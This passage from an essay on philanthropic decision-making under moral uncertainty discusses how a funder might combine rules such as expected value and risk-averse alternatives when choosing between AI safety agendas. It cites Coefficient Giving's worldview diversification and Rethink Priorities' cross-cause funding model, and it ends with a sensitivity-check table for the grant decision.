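| Follow the most credible rule | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Average the scores as they stand | 32% | 40% | 27% |
| Separate budget shares | 30% | 32% | 39% |
| Bargain, with no grants as the fallback | 14% | 29% | 57% |

A funder who is unsure which decision rule is right will probably also be unsure which of these procedures to use, and choosing among them seems to require another procedure. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that the evidence for any method of combining views is weak. It adds that the method may matter more than the ethical theories themselves, especially for someone with low credence in each of many theories.

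One response is to give each procedure a credence and take the weighted average of their budgets. With equal credences, the split is about 29%, 33% and 38%. This applies the budget-share method to the procedures themselves, so a sceptic can ask why the funder should trust it there. But the disagreement is limited, because A gets between 14% and 41% however the funder weights the four procedures. If the funder doubts the weights and averages over several sets of them, the result stays within that range, usually in a narrower part of it.

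A funder who is willing to average can therefore stop when further argument would shift less money than the errors in the original estimates. In the running example that point comes early, because nobody knows whether A lowers extinction risk by 1 point or by half a point. This reasoning doesn't refute someone who insists on following the single most credible option at every level.

### What funders do in practice

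Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has described its approach as worldview diversification since 2016. A worldview here combines moral values with beliefs about evidence and how change happens. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The organisation divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one, without converting their results to a single unit. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

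The organization's chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in the Stanford Social Innovation Review the alternative it wants to avoid. Animals would get the entire budget if a funder treated averting a year of animal suffering as at all similar in value to a year of human life, and nothing if the funder thought no amount of animal suffering compares. His staff do try to use shared units within each portfolio area.

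Coefficient Giving also presents the case against its policy, which is that an investor may need to diversify to avoid bankruptcy, but a philanthropist faces no real equivalent and so can back the best guess. It replies partly that returns diminish and that diversifying preserves the ability to change direction. Someone certain that maximizing expected value is the right rule could accept both reasons. Its main answer is that some values may have no common scale, which it admits is controversial. It also thinks that small donors, and people with strong convictions, can sensibly concentrate on one area.

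This policy is less helpful for choosing among alignment agendas. Work on extinction and s-risks would probably both fall under global catastrophic risk, where staff use a shared measure to look for the most impact. A donor who doubts expected value itself would have to divide the money again within that worldview.

Rethink Priorities has built tools that treat attitudes to risk more explicitly. A user of its *Moral Parliament Tool* chooses worldviews, including their attitudes to risk, sets a credence in each, and picks a method for reaching a joint decision about a list of charitable projects. Rethink Priorities published one custom example in which shrimp won under both a Borda count and ranked-choice voting, but warned that the assumptions were contentious and the example only a proof of concept. Its *2025 results* (2025) mention updates for comparing healthcare resources, global health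 charities and animal species. The organisation's narrower Portfolio Builder takes a donor's estimates of cost-effectiveness and attitude to risk, and shows how to divide money among global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities went further and launched a fund that gives away real money according to such a model. Researchers simulate the range of possible results for each recipient fund. They then score that range under each worldview, which has its own moral weights, its own discount for distant effects, and one of several risk profiles. One profile counts most results in full but discounts the most optimistic 2.5%. Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its *Methodology* that this threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results.

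The model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as that fund receives more money. It repeats this under each of six methods of combining worldviews, down from nine at launch, and averages the six budgets, weighting each by the credence in its method. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports a first distribution of more than $700,000.

When Rethink Priorities (2026) launched its model, a commenter put the share for animal welfare at 46% and questioned whether this made sense when AI might soon transform the world. Marcus Davis, who runs the organisation, replied that the model already cut the estimated value of non-AI work by 40%, a figure based on informal conversations and his own judgement. He said that raising the cut to 90% would not send much more money to AI, partly because some of the model's worldviews are too averse to long shots.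 Laura Duffy counted five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, that also ignore everything more than a century away. Other choices in the model therefore partly explain why changing the size of the cut has little effect on funding for AI.

Another commenter worried that the team's background in animal welfare and catastrophic risk might have influenced hundreds of small decisions. Davis disputed that description of the staff and asked for criticism of specific inputs, since the organisation had published them. Publishing the inputs lets outsiders find a biased number, but they may struggle to notice a worldview that nobody thought to include.

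The model has one fund for AI safety and doesn't treat s-risks separately, so it can't guide the choice between agendas A and B either. Rethink Priorities intends to assess Macroscopic Ventures, the funder closest to agenda B, for a future version of the model.

### Should everyone use the same rule?

A government agency spends taxpayers' money on risks that those taxpayers will bear. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* discusses contractualism, a moral theory on which we must be able to justify our actions to the people they affect, and argues that it favours the most reliable health programmes over work on existential risk. An agency has a stronger duty to justify its actions to those people than a private donor does, because it acts in its citizens' name. If most citizens would give up some average benefit to avoid a national disaster, the agency has a good reason to use a rule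 like REU, even if its director prefers expected value.

This doesn't give the agency a reason for difference-making risk aversion. Citizens can reasonably demand evidence that a programme works, but they have little reason to care whether their own agency or a foundation prevented the disaster. The same is true of the people a private donor hopes to help.

Donors who spend their own money are freer to act on their own attitude to risk than foundation staff, who should follow the approach the foundation promised its donors. Researchers can be cautious about their own income and still work on long shots, as long as a failure does the field little harm.

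Someone who thinks that only one decision rule is rational will object that a job title can't change which rule that is. That seems right, but an official could still have a duty to follow a rule the public has chosen, just as a lawyer may have to follow a client's instructions despite disagreeing with them.

When a field's funders use different rules, each rule in effect already gets a share of the budget. If funders allocate half the money by expected value, 30% by REU and 20% by difference-making risk aversion, they are in the same position as the three grant officers and can miss compromises like project Z unless they talk to one another. A small donor who is torn between rules also has less need to split a gift, because other funders already apply the rules the donor leaves out.

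### Checking a finished decision

Before making the grant, the funder should write down the rule or procedure behind it and look for changes that would reverse the choice. Rethink Priorities recommends trying the highest and lowest reasonable values of an uncertain input. If the same option wins at both, the funder can stop worrying about that input.

Suppose the funder has averaged the scores as they stand and chosen B, at 0.59, over A, at 0.53. Changing one input at a time, the record would look like this:

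| Input | Figure used | Change that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of astronomical suffering | −500 | A leads if it is above −450 |
| B's cut in the chance of astronomical suffering | 0.1 points | A leads below 0.09 |
| A's cut in extinction risk | 1 point | A leads above about 1.1 |
| Averted extinctions that end in astronomical suffering | 1.1% | A leads below about 0.3% |
| k in both cautious rules | 2 | A leads below about 1.5 |
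| Credences in expected value, REU and difference-making | 50, 30, 20 | A leads at 70, 10, 20; C leads at 50, 14, 36 |
| Scale for the scores | As they stand | A or C leads on other scales |

Most of these changes are small compared with the funder's uncertainty, so the case for B over A is weak. Even smaller changes can reverse the ranking when combined. If astronomical suffering is worth −470 and B cuts its chance by 0.094 points, A ranks above B, although neither change would be enough alone. A funder should therefore also test a few plausible combinations, especially of inputs that the same mistake could affect.

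Some inputs, such as the chance of a backfire, deserve a wider range than others, and assumptions about the distant future can matter even more. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes a model in which the future is worth 110 million times as much when risk falls after a dangerous period and value grows rapidly as when both stay constant. The funder would learn almost nothing from varying such a figure by 10% in each direction.

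When a small change reverses the choice, the funder can divide the money or pay for research on the input that matters most. Better evidence about how much B reduces the danger could settle the comparison with A, but no experiment will reveal the right value of k. The funder can only think harder about cases like Sheila's birds and check whether the answer is the same a month later. It also helps to date the record, because someone who has to defend the grant later could easily adjust a threshold such as 0.09 points.
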